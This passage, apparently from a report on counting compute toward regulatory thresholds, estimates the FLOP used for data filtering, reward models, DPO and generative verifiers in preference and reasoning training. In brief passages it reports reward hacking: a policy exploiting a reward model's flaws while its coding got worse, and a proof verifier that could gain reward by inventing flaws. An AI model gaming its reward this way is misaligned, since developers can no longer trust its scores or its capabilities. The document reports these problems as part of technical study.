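| Method | FLOP for selection | Share of one full pass, 7B model | Share of one full pass, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 10^8 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Embedding | 4.4 × 10^16 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity | 1.5 × 10^18 | 36% | 4% |
| LESS | 8.3 × 10^18 | About 200% | 20% |

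If only training compute counted, LESS would be the best choice. When the compute for selecting data is also counted, BM25 and embedding selection did better for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter model, LESS uses twice as much compute as training on all the data, so it cannot save compute on a single task. At 70 billion parameters, perplexity selection and LESS did better once the model trained on more than 5% of the data pool.

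Yin and Rush estimate from fitted curves that perplexity selection becomes worthwhile when the model being trained is about 5 times as large as the selector, and gradient selection when it is about 10 times as large. Spreading the selection compute over several tasks also helps. With a 7-billion-parameter selector, LESS matched the best lower-compute methods at 10 tasks and beat them at 20.

These ratios come from fine-tuning for specific tasks and may not hold for pretraining. The example model is just over 6 times as large as the 8-billion-parameter reader, but that does not show the reader is worth the compute it uses. The same 8 × 10^23 FLOP could instead train the example model on another 2.7 trillion tokens. The reader is worth using only if it improves the example model, relative to a low-compute classifier, by more than that extra training would.

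*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selected documents that resemble benchmark questions, and on average a model trained on them needed 4.7 times less compute to match one trained on unfiltered data. The factor ranged from 1.8 to 10.4 on the individual benchmarks reported. A small classifier may already provide much of that gain, so these figures don't measure how much a larger one would add.

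More recent work includes selection in the total, with mixed results on how much it costs:

- *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) compared 4 billion selected tokens with 10 billion unselected ones for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Selection took about 42% of the GPU-hours, yet the whole pipeline used 1.7 times fewer FLOP and adapted the model better to its new material.
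- *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports 6,800 GPU-hours for choosing data and 38,600 for training, so selection took 15% of the total. Most of it went into estimating each document's influence on small models, all below 1 billion parameters.
- *BLISS* (2025) uses a small stand-in model to estimate influence, and its developers call the extra training negligible next to pretraining.

With enough compute, filtering might stop being useful. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a random sample of 670 million tokens from a web crawl and on five filtered versions of that sample. Small models did better with filtered data, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough. The filtered versions contained less text, so models that kept training on them ran out of new things to learn sooner.

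Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens could become better than filtering it at about 10^30 FLOP. They extrapolated this figure, which is more than 100,000 times the example model's compute, from much smaller runs. For current frontier models, the practical question is how strictly to filter, and the evidence is inconsistent. The benchmark-matching study found that the best share of documents to keep changes with the compute budget, while *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend for ordinary quality classifiers. Changing the cutoff takes no extra classifier compute because the documents have already been scored.

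### One filtered corpus, many models

Developers often reuse a filtered corpus. Four of the K2-Horizon models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and outside projects such as *EngGPT2* (2026) have trained on FineWeb-Edu. Essential AI expects the cost of labelling its dataset to be spread over many later projects, since anyone can now use the existing labels to select documents in minutes.

There are three ways to assign the filtering compute. Suppose the K2 Team had filtered its shared corpus by running an 8-billion-parameter model on 50 trillion raw tokens, which would take 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The table shows the compute assigned to the smallest and largest of the four models as a percentage of each model's own pretraining compute.

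| Method | 3.7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Assign the full cost to every model | 161% | 19% |
| Divide it equally among the four | 40% | 5% |
| Divide it in proportion to pretraining compute | 13% | 13% |

For a legal threshold, the safest method is to count the full filtering compute toward every model, since each one benefited from all of the filtering. As with a shared reward model, the double counting does no harm. With a small classifier, the choice of method hardly matters. At 10^22 FLOP, even the full filtering compute is only 2% of the 3.7B model's pretraining compute.

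Dividing the compute among models makes more sense for a company's total compute or energy use, where each operation should count once. Proportional division is fairer than equal division because it does not assign a small model compute that mainly served a large one. For example, *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (2026) reports that preparing the web data for a family of Arabic language models took 2.35 megawatt-hours, more than the 2.1 for training the smallest model but about a tenth of the 22.9 for the largest. The preparation also covered dozens of other languages, and the researchers suggest spreading its energy use over future projects.

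If a model uses only part of a corpus, the developer should count only the compute used to score the raw text from which that part came. EngGPT2's developers took FineWeb-Edu pages only from crawls made between 2021 and 2025, so scoring the older crawls contributed nothing to their model. A developer that keeps a separate log for each crawl can calculate this easily and, when a new crawl arrives, only has to add the compute for scoring its pages.

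## Reward models in preference training

A reward model that returns only a score usually reads a few billion tokens, while a data filter may read trillions. Training a reward model as large as the example model and using it for a round of preference training takes less than 0.05% of the example's pretraining compute. The share can reach a few per cent if the developer pretrains the reward model separately on trillions of tokens. Much larger figures usually come from counting the pretraining of a shared base model twice.

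### From language model to reward model

Most scoring reward models follow the recipe of InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022):

1. Start from a checkpoint (a saved copy) of the main model, usually one already fine-tuned on demonstrations.
2. Replace the output layer. The old layer gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. The new one turns the network's final vector into a single number, the reward.
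3. Collect answers to the same prompt and have people, or another model, mark which is better.
4. Train the network to give the better answer the higher reward.

The standard loss for one pair is:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse))

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward for an answer y, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so a single reward has no meaning on its own. The loss is 0.69 when the rewards are equal and 0.13 when the better answer's reward is higher by 2.

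Suppose the example model's developer trains a reward model of equal size on 2 million pairs, with 1,000 tokens in each answer. That is 4 billion tokens:

6 × 50 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^9 = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP

This is 0.016% of pretraining. Generating the answers with the main model adds another 4 × 10^20.

Counting pairs can overstate training compute. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Nine answers make 36 pairs, but the reward model processes each answer only once, and the software then compares the nine rewards in every combination. A developer that assumed two answers were processed for every pair would count 72 answers instead of 9. If the example's 2 million pairs came from rankings of nine, training would take only 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

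Generating a million 1,000-token answers with the example model and training an equal-sized reward model on them takes 4 × 10^20 FLOP. The developer would need almost 190 million answers to reach 1% of pretraining compute, so the millions of answers that Epoch AI says labs might generate for a reward model would add little to the total at this scale.

### The other models in the loop

During reinforcement learning, the reward model reads each answer once. For 20 million answers of 1,000 tokens, an equal-sized reward model uses:

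2 × 50 × 10^9 × 20 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^21 FLOP

The classic method also needs a reference model, a frozen copy of the main model from before reinforcement learning. Without it, the main model can drift towards odd text that happens to score well. The software therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward:

adjusted reward = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y))

π(y) is the probability that the main model gives to the answer, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference model has to read every answer to calculate its probability, which takes 2N per token.

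A value function predicts the reward, and the main model's update depends on whether the answer did better or worse than predicted. A separate value function makes its predictions in one forward pass (2N) and then trains on the actual results (6N).

| Model | Work per answer | FLOP per token | FLOP for 20 million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Writes it, then trains on it | 8N | 8 × 10^21 |
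| Reward model | Reads it | 2N | 2 × 10^21 |
| Reference model | Reads it | 2N | 2 × 10^21 |
| Separate value function | Reads it, then trains on it | 8N | 8 × 10^21 |

If all four models are the same size, the auxiliary models together use more compute than the main model, and the value function uses two thirds of that auxiliary compute. The whole loop uses only 0.27% of the example's pretraining compute.

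OpenAI reduced the auxiliary models' share of training compute by using reward models with 6 billion parameters, even for its main model with 175 billion. It chose the smaller size to save compute and because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. That instability made the larger reward model a poor starting point for the value function, which OpenAI initialized from the reward model's weights.

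Many developers now train without a value function. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the main model generates several answers to each prompt, and the software compares each answer's reward with the group's average. This average replaces the value network and takes little compute to calculate, although the developer has to generate several answers per prompt. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO for its reinforcement-learning runs.

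This saving matters most for long rollouts. The example model's reasoning training has 4 trillion tokens, 200 times as many as the preference training above. A separate value function of equal size would take 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as the reasoning training. The EU exempts the three quarters of this compute spent on training the value function. But if one forward pass each by the value function, the reference model and an equal-sized reward model counts, the three passes would add 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and take the example model over the 10^25 threshold.

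### What developers have reported

OpenAI measured InstructGPT's compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP each). Pretraining the underlying GPT-3 model took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, fine-tuning on demonstrations took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60. The two later stages together used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining. The reward model trained on answers to about 33,000 prompts. Even with nine answers per prompt and 2,048 tokens per answer, its training would have taken only 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.007% of GPT-3's pretraining compute.

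In 2023, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for Llama 2, using about 2.9 million comparisons in total. If both models had 70 billion parameters and were trained on every comparison, at 1,000 tokens per answer, their training would have taken 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP. That is 0.6% of the pretraining compute of the largest Llama 2 model, and the real figure is probably lower because these assumptions are generous.

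With Llama 3, Meta used its reward model mainly to choose training data. The main model generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the best, and the main model was trained on that answer. If both models had N parameters, scoring 30 answers would take 60N FLOP per token of answer length, while training on the selected answer would take 6N. The reward model would therefore use ten times as much compute as the fine-tuning it supported, and generating the answers would take another 60N.

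Scoring candidate answers could take substantial compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of pretraining. If every fine-tuning example had been the best of 30 new answers, scoring would have taken 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 9% of pretraining. The true figure must be far lower, since Meta also fine-tuned on other data, and Erben and colleagues guessed the batch size from pretraining. Still, a developer that selects answers this way should count the compute used to score every candidate, including the rejected ones.

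More recent reward models use more data but are often small. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that open reward models perform poorly mainly because of limitations in preference data. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, including the one that *Rufus-Air* used, on 26 million pairs. At 1,000 tokens per answer, training the largest took about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, twice as much as training the example's reward model.

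### How large a reward model needs to be

Several results suggest that a scoring reward model can be much smaller than the model it trains. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found only marginal gains from enlarging these models from 7 or 8 billion parameters to 70 billion. Reward models that write out their reasoning improved much more with size.

*CodeScaler* (2026) compared reward models for programming by training a main model with each and testing the result. The main model's average score rose from 35.4 with a reward model of 1.7 billion parameters to 38.6 with one of 8 billion. An older reward model with 7 billion parameters led to a score of 33.2, so the newer models' better training method made up for a fourfold difference in size.

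Labelling the data can take more compute than training a small reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a fixed reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences for training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The test used 128 prompts with 8,192 answers each, or about a million answers. If the training and test answers were similar in length, scoring the test answers with the large model took at least ten times as much compute as training the 4-billion-parameter model once.

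A developer can also freeze the language model and train only the new output layer. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) did this for models that read images, with a layer of 2,048 parameters on the smallest. That version scored 66.9% on a benchmark of preference judgements, slightly above the published result for GPT-4o. Reading 15,000 pairs of 1,000-token answers with a frozen copy of the example model would take 3 × 10^18 FLOP, 400 times less than the full recipe.

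The benchmark score was a poor guide to usefulness, though. Another output layer, trained on the main model's own successes and failures, scored lower on the benchmark but was better at picking captions that mentioned only objects in the picture. A comparison of two reward models' compute should therefore include how well each improves the main model, since benchmark accuracy may not show this.

### Tülu 3 and training without a reward model

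Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. It trains the main model on pairs of answers with almost the same loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_better) ÷ π_ref(y_better)) − log(π(y_worse) ÷ π_ref(y_worse))])

DPO's formula replaces the reward with how much more probable an answer is under the main model than under the reference model, so the main model in effect serves as its own reward model. DPO also needs no value function, and the main model does not have to generate new answers during training.

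Erben and colleagues work through AllenAI's use of DPO on Tülu 3 405B. Before preference training, the developers collected answers from the model itself and a pool of outside models. Another capable model graded the answers, and the developers used the grades to form pairs. The reference model then calculated each answer's probability, which the developers could store, and the main model trained on the pairs.

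For the total, Erben and colleagues leave out the reusable data and count only the last two steps, because the reference model's probabilities are useless for training any other model. Over 150 million tokens:

- Main model, training: 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 150 × 10^6 ≈ 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP
- Reference model, reading: 2 × 405 × 10^9 × 150 × 10^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

The total of about 5 × 10^20 FLOP is roughly 0.001% of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP already used to train the model. This training raised the average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues call the gain marginal, but they warn that such training can strengthen particular capabilities much more than one would expect from its compute.

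Even without a reward model, a model still did some of the judging, and the calculation leaves out this grader's compute. The omission is small here. Suppose a model with 405 billion parameters had written twice as many tokens as the final pairs contain, and another of the same size had read them all to grade them. Together they would have used about as much compute as the DPO run, and the total would still be under 0.003% of the compute used in earlier training.

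### Reward models with their own pretraining

Two projects from 2025 trained reward models on far more data than usual. For WorldPM, Wang, Lin and colleagues took 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and used readers' votes as labels. The pairs contain about 30 billion tokens, or 1,000 per answer. Training the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, took:

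6 × 72 × 10^9 × 30 × 10^9 ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

This is ten times the compute used for the example's reward model, but only 0.17% of the example's pretraining compute. The paper describes the dataset as modest compared with the trillions of tokens used in ordinary pretraining.

More data made models of every size better at spotting answers with planted errors or irrelevant content. On questions with a definite answer, the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not generalise. More data brought no clear improvement on matters of taste. Using WorldPM as the starting point for the reward model of a 32-billion-parameter main model raised the main model's score from 56.6 to 64.5 on an internal coding test and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing.

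These results weaken the case for very large scoring models. Wang, Lin and colleagues point out that developers can now check most mathematics and code with rules, so developers depend on reward models mainly for subjective tasks, where extra data helped least.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, went much further with a method called POLAR. Their reward model learns to tell whether two texts came from the same language model. One model writes two continuations of a passage and a different model writes a third. The reward model trains, with the usual pairwise loss, to score the pair from the same model above a pair from different models. This needs no labels, so the dataset can grow as long as there is compute to generate it. The reward model then trains on 150,000 examples ranked by people. In use, it compares the main model's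 answer with a reference answer.

The 7-billion-parameter version trained on 3.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 7 × 10^9 × 3.6 × 10^12 ≈ 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The reported use of 912 H800 chips for 175 hours is consistent with this if the chips ran at about 27% of their peak speed. The reward model's base had been trained on 4 trillion tokens, so turning it into a reward model took nearly as much compute as training the base. Generating the data also took compute. Most of the texts came from 131 models and checkpoints averaging about 12 billion parameters, which used roughly 9 × 10^22 FLOP if each wrote an equal share.

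In total, that is 3% of the example's pretraining compute. In the same study, pretraining the reward model took 35 times as many chip-hours as the longest reinforcement learning run in which it scored answers.

POLAR raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3, against 49.6 with WorldPM. But POLAR also had reference answers written by strong models such as GPT-4o, and some of the gain came from those. A test on another main model, InternLM3-8B, separates the effects:

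| Reward model with 7 billion parameters | Main model's average score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 56.5 |
| Ordinary reward model | 59.7 |
| With reference answers | 60.8 |
| With reference answers and POLAR pretraining | 63.2 |

The pretraining accounts for 2.4 of the 6.7 points gained. A version with 1.8 billion parameters reached 62.6 with about a fifteenth of the pretraining compute. Dou and colleagues' scaling formula, fitted to models of up to 1 billion parameters, predicts that ten times as much compute lowers the reward model's error by only about 8%.

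The table compares the compute used to train reward models, assuming 1,000 tokens per answer where developers did not publish a length. It excludes the compute used to generate data and train the base models.

| Reward model | Parameters | Training data | FLOP | Share of the example's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 6 billion | Up to 300,000 answers | Up to 2.2 × 10^19 | 0.0003% |
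| Example model's | 50 billion | 2 million pairs | 1.2 × 10^21 | 0.016% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 8 billion | 26 million pairs | 2.5 × 10^21 | 0.03% |
| POLAR, small | 1.8 billion | 0.94 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10^22 | 0.14% |
| WorldPM | 72 billion | 15 million pairs | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.17% |
| POLAR, large | 7 billion | 3.6 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 | 2% |

So even POLAR would not put the example model over the EU threshold, but a larger version could. A 50-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same 3.6 trillion tokens would require 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the example's remaining margin. The EU's exemption for training reward models would exclude this compute from the total, but the upstream rule of Casper and colleagues would include it unless the reward model was open.

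Some later work has tried to learn from unlabelled text with much less compute. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) split web documents into beginnings and endings and trained reward models to prefer some endings to others. They report steady benchmark gains from 11 million tokens, whereas POLAR used over 300,000 times as many. Training even a reward model as large as the example on 11 million tokens would take only 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP.

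### Counting the base model twice

The easiest way to get a large figure for a reward model is to include its base by mistake. The example's reward model starts from the main model's own checkpoint, so someone might put its training compute at 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining plus 1.2 × 10^21 for the pairs. Both numbers are correct, but adding them to the main model's total counts the same pretraining run twice:

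- Wrong: 9.1 × 10^24 + 7.5 × 10^24 + 1.2 × 10^21 ≈ 1.66 × 10^25 FLOP
- Right: 9.1 × 10^24 + 1.2 × 10^21 ≈ 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The wrong total is well above the EU threshold. Making the same mistake for the reference model and the value function would raise it to 3.2 × 10^25. Counting the shared pretraining once, then adding only the compute each copy used after it split off, avoids this error. Erben and colleagues recommend the same method for merged models derived from a common base. Counting chip-hours also avoids double counting, because the pretraining run appears only once in the cluster's records.

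When a reward model comes from a different family than the main model, adding its base model's training compute would not be double counting. The *Rufus-Air* reward model is based on Qwen3-8B, whose training on about 36 trillion tokens took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the example model's total includes none of that compute. Adding it would mean counting inherited compute, which the likely reading of the EU annex leaves out. The same applies if a company builds a reward model from its previous flagship, unless the new main model also started from those weights.

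When it is unclear whether a published compute figure includes the base model, dividing the figure by six times the parameter count gives the implied number of training tokens. A result in the billions suggests preference data alone, and one in the trillions suggests that pretraining is included. POLAR is an exception because both of its stages used trillions of tokens, so a developer would need each stage's token count to separate them.

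## Generative verifiers and model judges in reasoning training

A generative verifier as large as the example model would use 8 × 10^23 FLOP if it wrote four short judgements on every rollout. That is half as much as the example model uses in reasoning training, and almost enough to bring the total up to the EU threshold. The figure depends heavily on how much the verifier writes, which developers rarely publish. Many reasoning tasks don't need a verifier model, because a program can check the answer.

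### Checking answers with a program

DeepSeek-AI relied mostly on programs to score answers when training the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In mathematics, the model puts its final answer in a box, and software gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. In programming, software runs the model's code against a set of tests. These checks don't require training an auxiliary model or keeping one in GPU memory. They can be slow, so the developers scheduled them alongside other work.

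A model may still help write the tests. DeepSeek-AI collected 7,655 problems from programming competitions whose organisers had not published their test cases, so it used an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write programs that generated test cases. If DeepSeek-V2.5, which has 21 billion active parameters, wrote 10,000 tokens per problem, this took about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the example's pretraining compute.

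DeepSeek-AI kept reward models out of reasoning tasks for two reasons. The main model can learn to exploit a reward model's flaws (reward hacking), and retraining the reward model in response takes substantial compute. In one run with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the main model got worse at programming. DeepSeek-AI still used reward models for general conversation, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

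### Tasks that a program cannot check

Rule-based checking works only if the reference answer has a fixed form, which restricts training to subjects such as mathematics, code and logic puzzles. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) extended training to other subjects with a generative verifier that compares each answer with a reference. DeepSeek-AI used a similar method for some questions when preparing fine-tuning data for R1. DeepSeek-V3 read the reference and the new answer, explained its analysis and judged the new answer correct or incorrect.

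Proofs are harder to check because there may be no final answer to match, and a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning. DeepSeek-AI left proofs out of R1's training for this reason. Proofs in a formal language such as Lean are an exception. A program can check every step, so a developer that trains only on formal proofs needs no model judge.

Creative writing has no reference answer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that compares its own answers using rubrics, or written lists of criteria. Moonshot AI also trained a separate judge to find sentences that make factual claims unsupported by the context.

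Long agent tasks need a judge that can follow a trajectory, the record of an agent's actions and their results. The judge in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) marks each rubric criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable. Another model proposes new criteria by comparing failed runs with successful ones, so maintaining the rubric also takes compute. *Reward Engine* (2026) notes that model judges are also sensitive to the order and presentation of answers. It tests a reward against counterexamples, repairs it and then freezes it before use.

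### From a single token to a written critique

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) turned scoring into ordinary text prediction. Its simplest verifier is given a problem, a solution and a question asking whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability that the next token is "Yes". This takes about as much compute as a scoring reward model, because the verifier generates almost no text.

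A stronger version of the verifier writes a step-by-step check before it answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the checks used for training, guided by a reference solution, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right verdict. The trained verifier writes 32 checks of each solution, and the results are averaged. Choosing among several solutions this way raised the share of school mathematics problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. But if each check is as long as the solution, reading the solution and writing 32 checks takes 33 times as much compute as reading it once.

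Zhang and colleagues normally train the verifier to solve problems as well as judge them:

loss = loss on judgements + λ × loss on correct solutions

The number λ sets the weight given to the solutions. The researchers expected learning to solve problems and learning to verify solutions to help each other. This was an early case of one network being trained to do both.

### Training a verifier for proofs

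Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used a generative verifier to train a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. They built the verifier as follows:

1. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs.
2. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0.
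3. Another DeepSeek model, already fine-tuned on mathematics and code, learned through reinforcement learning to write an analysis of each proof and finish with a score.

If s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the verifier's, the reward for a correctly formatted analysis is:

reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

The verifier could still earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaw. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which reads the verifier's analysis and judges whether the problems it lists exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. They also trained the improved verifier on the meta-verifier's data, so it could do both tasks.

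The proof generator writes a proof and then an analysis of that proof. For correctly formatted output, its reward is:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-analysis score

The self-analysis score is high if the generator's own score is close to the verifier's and the problems the generator lists are real. Each rollout therefore needs at least two judgements from the verifier.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues replaced human labelling with more compute. The verifier writes several analyses of a proof, and several meta-checks test each analysis that reports a problem. The proof gets the lowest score given if enough of the analyses with that score are confirmed by a majority of their meta-checks, and full marks if no reported problem is confirmed. The researchers discard unclear cases or send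 them to experts. This process supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training.

### Compute per rollout token

Let N be the main model's active parameters and V the verifier's. The main model, also called the policy, uses 8N FLOP per rollout token. A verifier that only scores the rollout reads each token once, for 2V. A generative verifier also writes k judgements, each r times as long as the rollout. That makes kr written tokens for every rollout token, at 2V each:

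verifier's running compute per rollout token = 2V + 2V × kr = 2V(1 + kr)

Suppose the example's verifier also has 50 billion active parameters and writes four judgements of 5,000 tokens on each rollout of 20,000 tokens, so k = 4 and r = 0.25. Over 4 trillion rollout tokens, its running compute is:

2 × 50 × 10^9 × (1 + 4 × 0.25) × 4 × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

The verifier also needs training. If it learns by reinforcement learning on a tenth as many rollout tokens as the policy, this takes:

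8 × 50 × 10^9 × 0.4 × 10^12 = 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP

Dividing the verifier's running compute by the policy's 8N gives a ratio that works for any model:

verifier ÷ policy = (V ÷ N) × (1 + kr) ÷ 4

| Verifier's active parameters | Judgements (k) | Relative length (r) | Running compute in FLOP | Share of the policy's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | None, score only | 0 | 4 × 10^23 | 25% |
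| 50 billion | 1 | 0.25 | 5 × 10^23 | 31% |
| 50 billion | 4 | 0.25 | 8 × 10^23 | 50% |
| 50 billion | 4 | 1 | 2 × 10^24 | 125% |
| 50 billion | 32 | 0.25 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 225% |
| 100 billion | 4 | 0.25 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 100% |
| 8 billion | 4 | 0.25 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 8% |
| 8 billion | 32 | 0.25 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 36% |

A fifth judgement would bring the verifier to the 45,000 tokens per rollout that use up the example's margin, even without the verifier's training.

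The formula applies if the software processes the rollout once, stores the result and reuses it for every judgement. If it processes the rollout again for each judgement, the compute is 2Vk(1 + r) per token, and the example's 8 × 10^23 FLOP becomes 2 × 10^24. A developer that knows only how many judgements its verifier generated could misestimate the compute by a factor of 2.5.

A verifier may also skip most of the rollout. The helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* scored only the final summary that followed the reasoning. If the example's verifier read only the last 2,000 tokens of each rollout and still wrote four judgements of 5,000 tokens, its running compute would fall to 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If a program checked half of the rollouts instead, the verifier's compute would halve.

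### Comparisons, rubrics and checks on the judge

Some judging methods need a different formula. Kimi K2 ranks its answers by comparing them in pairs, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of answers. Eight answers to one prompt make 28 pairs. If the judge reads both answers afresh each time and writes a quarter of an answer's length about each pair, the total is:

2V × 28 × (2 + 0.25) ÷ 8 ≈ 16V per rollout token

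For a judge as large as the policy, that is almost twice the policy's own compute. The technical report does not specify the number of answers in a group or whether the judge compares every pair, so this is only an illustration.

Rubrics can also increase a judge's compute. A judge that marks ten criteria in one pass processes the trajectory once, using 2V per token. Ten separate calls that each process it from the start use 20V per token, even if every verdict is a single word.

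The automatic labelling for *DeepSeekMath-V2* could take more compute than either method. Its developers do not publish how many analyses or checks they used. Suppose the verifier writes eight analyses of a proof, all of them report problems, and each one gets four meta-checks, with every text a quarter as long as the proof. Counting each text as read once at each stage:

- The verifier reads the proof (1) and writes eight analyses (2), for 3 times the proof's length.
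- The meta-checks read the proof (1) and the analyses (2), then add 32 texts of their own (8), for 11 times the proof's length.

At 2V per token, the total is 28V for each token of the proof, or 3.5 times the compute an equal-sized generator uses to write that proof and learn from it. This total applies only to proofs that the developers label for the verifier's training, but a developer that recorded only the verifier's gradient updates would miss all of this compute.

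Newer methods use more models. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a model lists one to five points that a good critique should cover, the judge writes its critique, and a frozen verifier checks the critique against the list. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two recipes, Rubric ARM and RUBRIC ARROW, that alternate between training a rubric generator and training a judge. A third, EvoRubrics, trains the rubric generator together with the main model. A compute estimate needs a separate token count for each of these models, multiplied by that model's active parameters.

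### What extra judgements are worth

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, published one of the few training times for a generative judge. Their DeepSeek-GRM-27B first writes the principles that matter for a question, then critiques each answer and gives it a score from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning took 19.2 hours and reinforcement learning 15.6 hours on 128 Nvidia A100 chips. At half the chips' peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second:

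34.8 × 128 × 3,600 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP

This figure is about 0.03% of the example's pretraining compute. The 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP allowed for training the example's verifier is 64 times this figure, which is generous by the standards of early 2025.

The judge's average score on reward-model benchmarks rose from 67.9 with one judgement to 70.6 with eight, but only to 71.0 with 32. If each judgement is a quarter as long as the answer, going from eight to 32 triples the running compute for a gain of 0.4 points. Using a scoring model to pick out the better half of the judgements raised the score to 72.0 with only eight.

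Reference answers helped far more, raising the judge's accuracy from 59.8% to 91.6% on questions where correctness is objective. Without them, the judge did worse than a scoring reward model of the same size, which reached 66.7%. A developer can therefore often save verifier compute by collecting reference answers.

The same study also compared more votes with a larger judge. On one benchmark, 32 judgements from the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5, and a single judgement from a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4. Liu and colleagues conclude that extra judgements can improve performance more than extra parameters. However, a model of DeepSeek-V3's design uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. If judgements are a quarter as long as the answer, one from the larger model would take about a fifth as much compute as 32 from the smaller one. The larger judge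 also had less training and no reinforcement learning.

Liu and colleagues say that inefficiency limits the use of generative judges in large-scale reinforcement learning. They also expect eight judgements run in parallel to take little longer than one. A developer that tracks only how long each training step takes could therefore add judgements without noticing the extra compute.

### Published figures for reinforcement learning

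DeepSeek-AI gives unusually detailed figures for R1. The company first trained R1-Zero, which learned to reason from reinforcement learning alone, and used it to help create fine-tuning data for R1. The table compares each stage with the 2.788 million H800-hours used for DeepSeek-V3's full training, a figure that *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes from the V3 report.

| Stage | H800-hours | Share of DeepSeek-V3's training |
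|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.6% |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | 1.5% |
| Total | 147,000 | 5.3% |

Epoch AI gives a much higher share in its essay on compute-based policies, which puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at one fifth of the base model's pretraining compute. DeepSeek-AI's published settings allow a check. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs per step. The maximum length was 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. If every output had reached the maximum, the run would have covered 2.1 × 10^11 tokens:

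8 × 37 × 10^9 × 2.1 × 10^11 ≈ 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the upper limit is 1.9%. Attention over such long texts might double or triple this limit, which would still be far below a fifth. The roughly 20 to 80 split that Erben and colleagues cite for R1 looks too high for the same reason.

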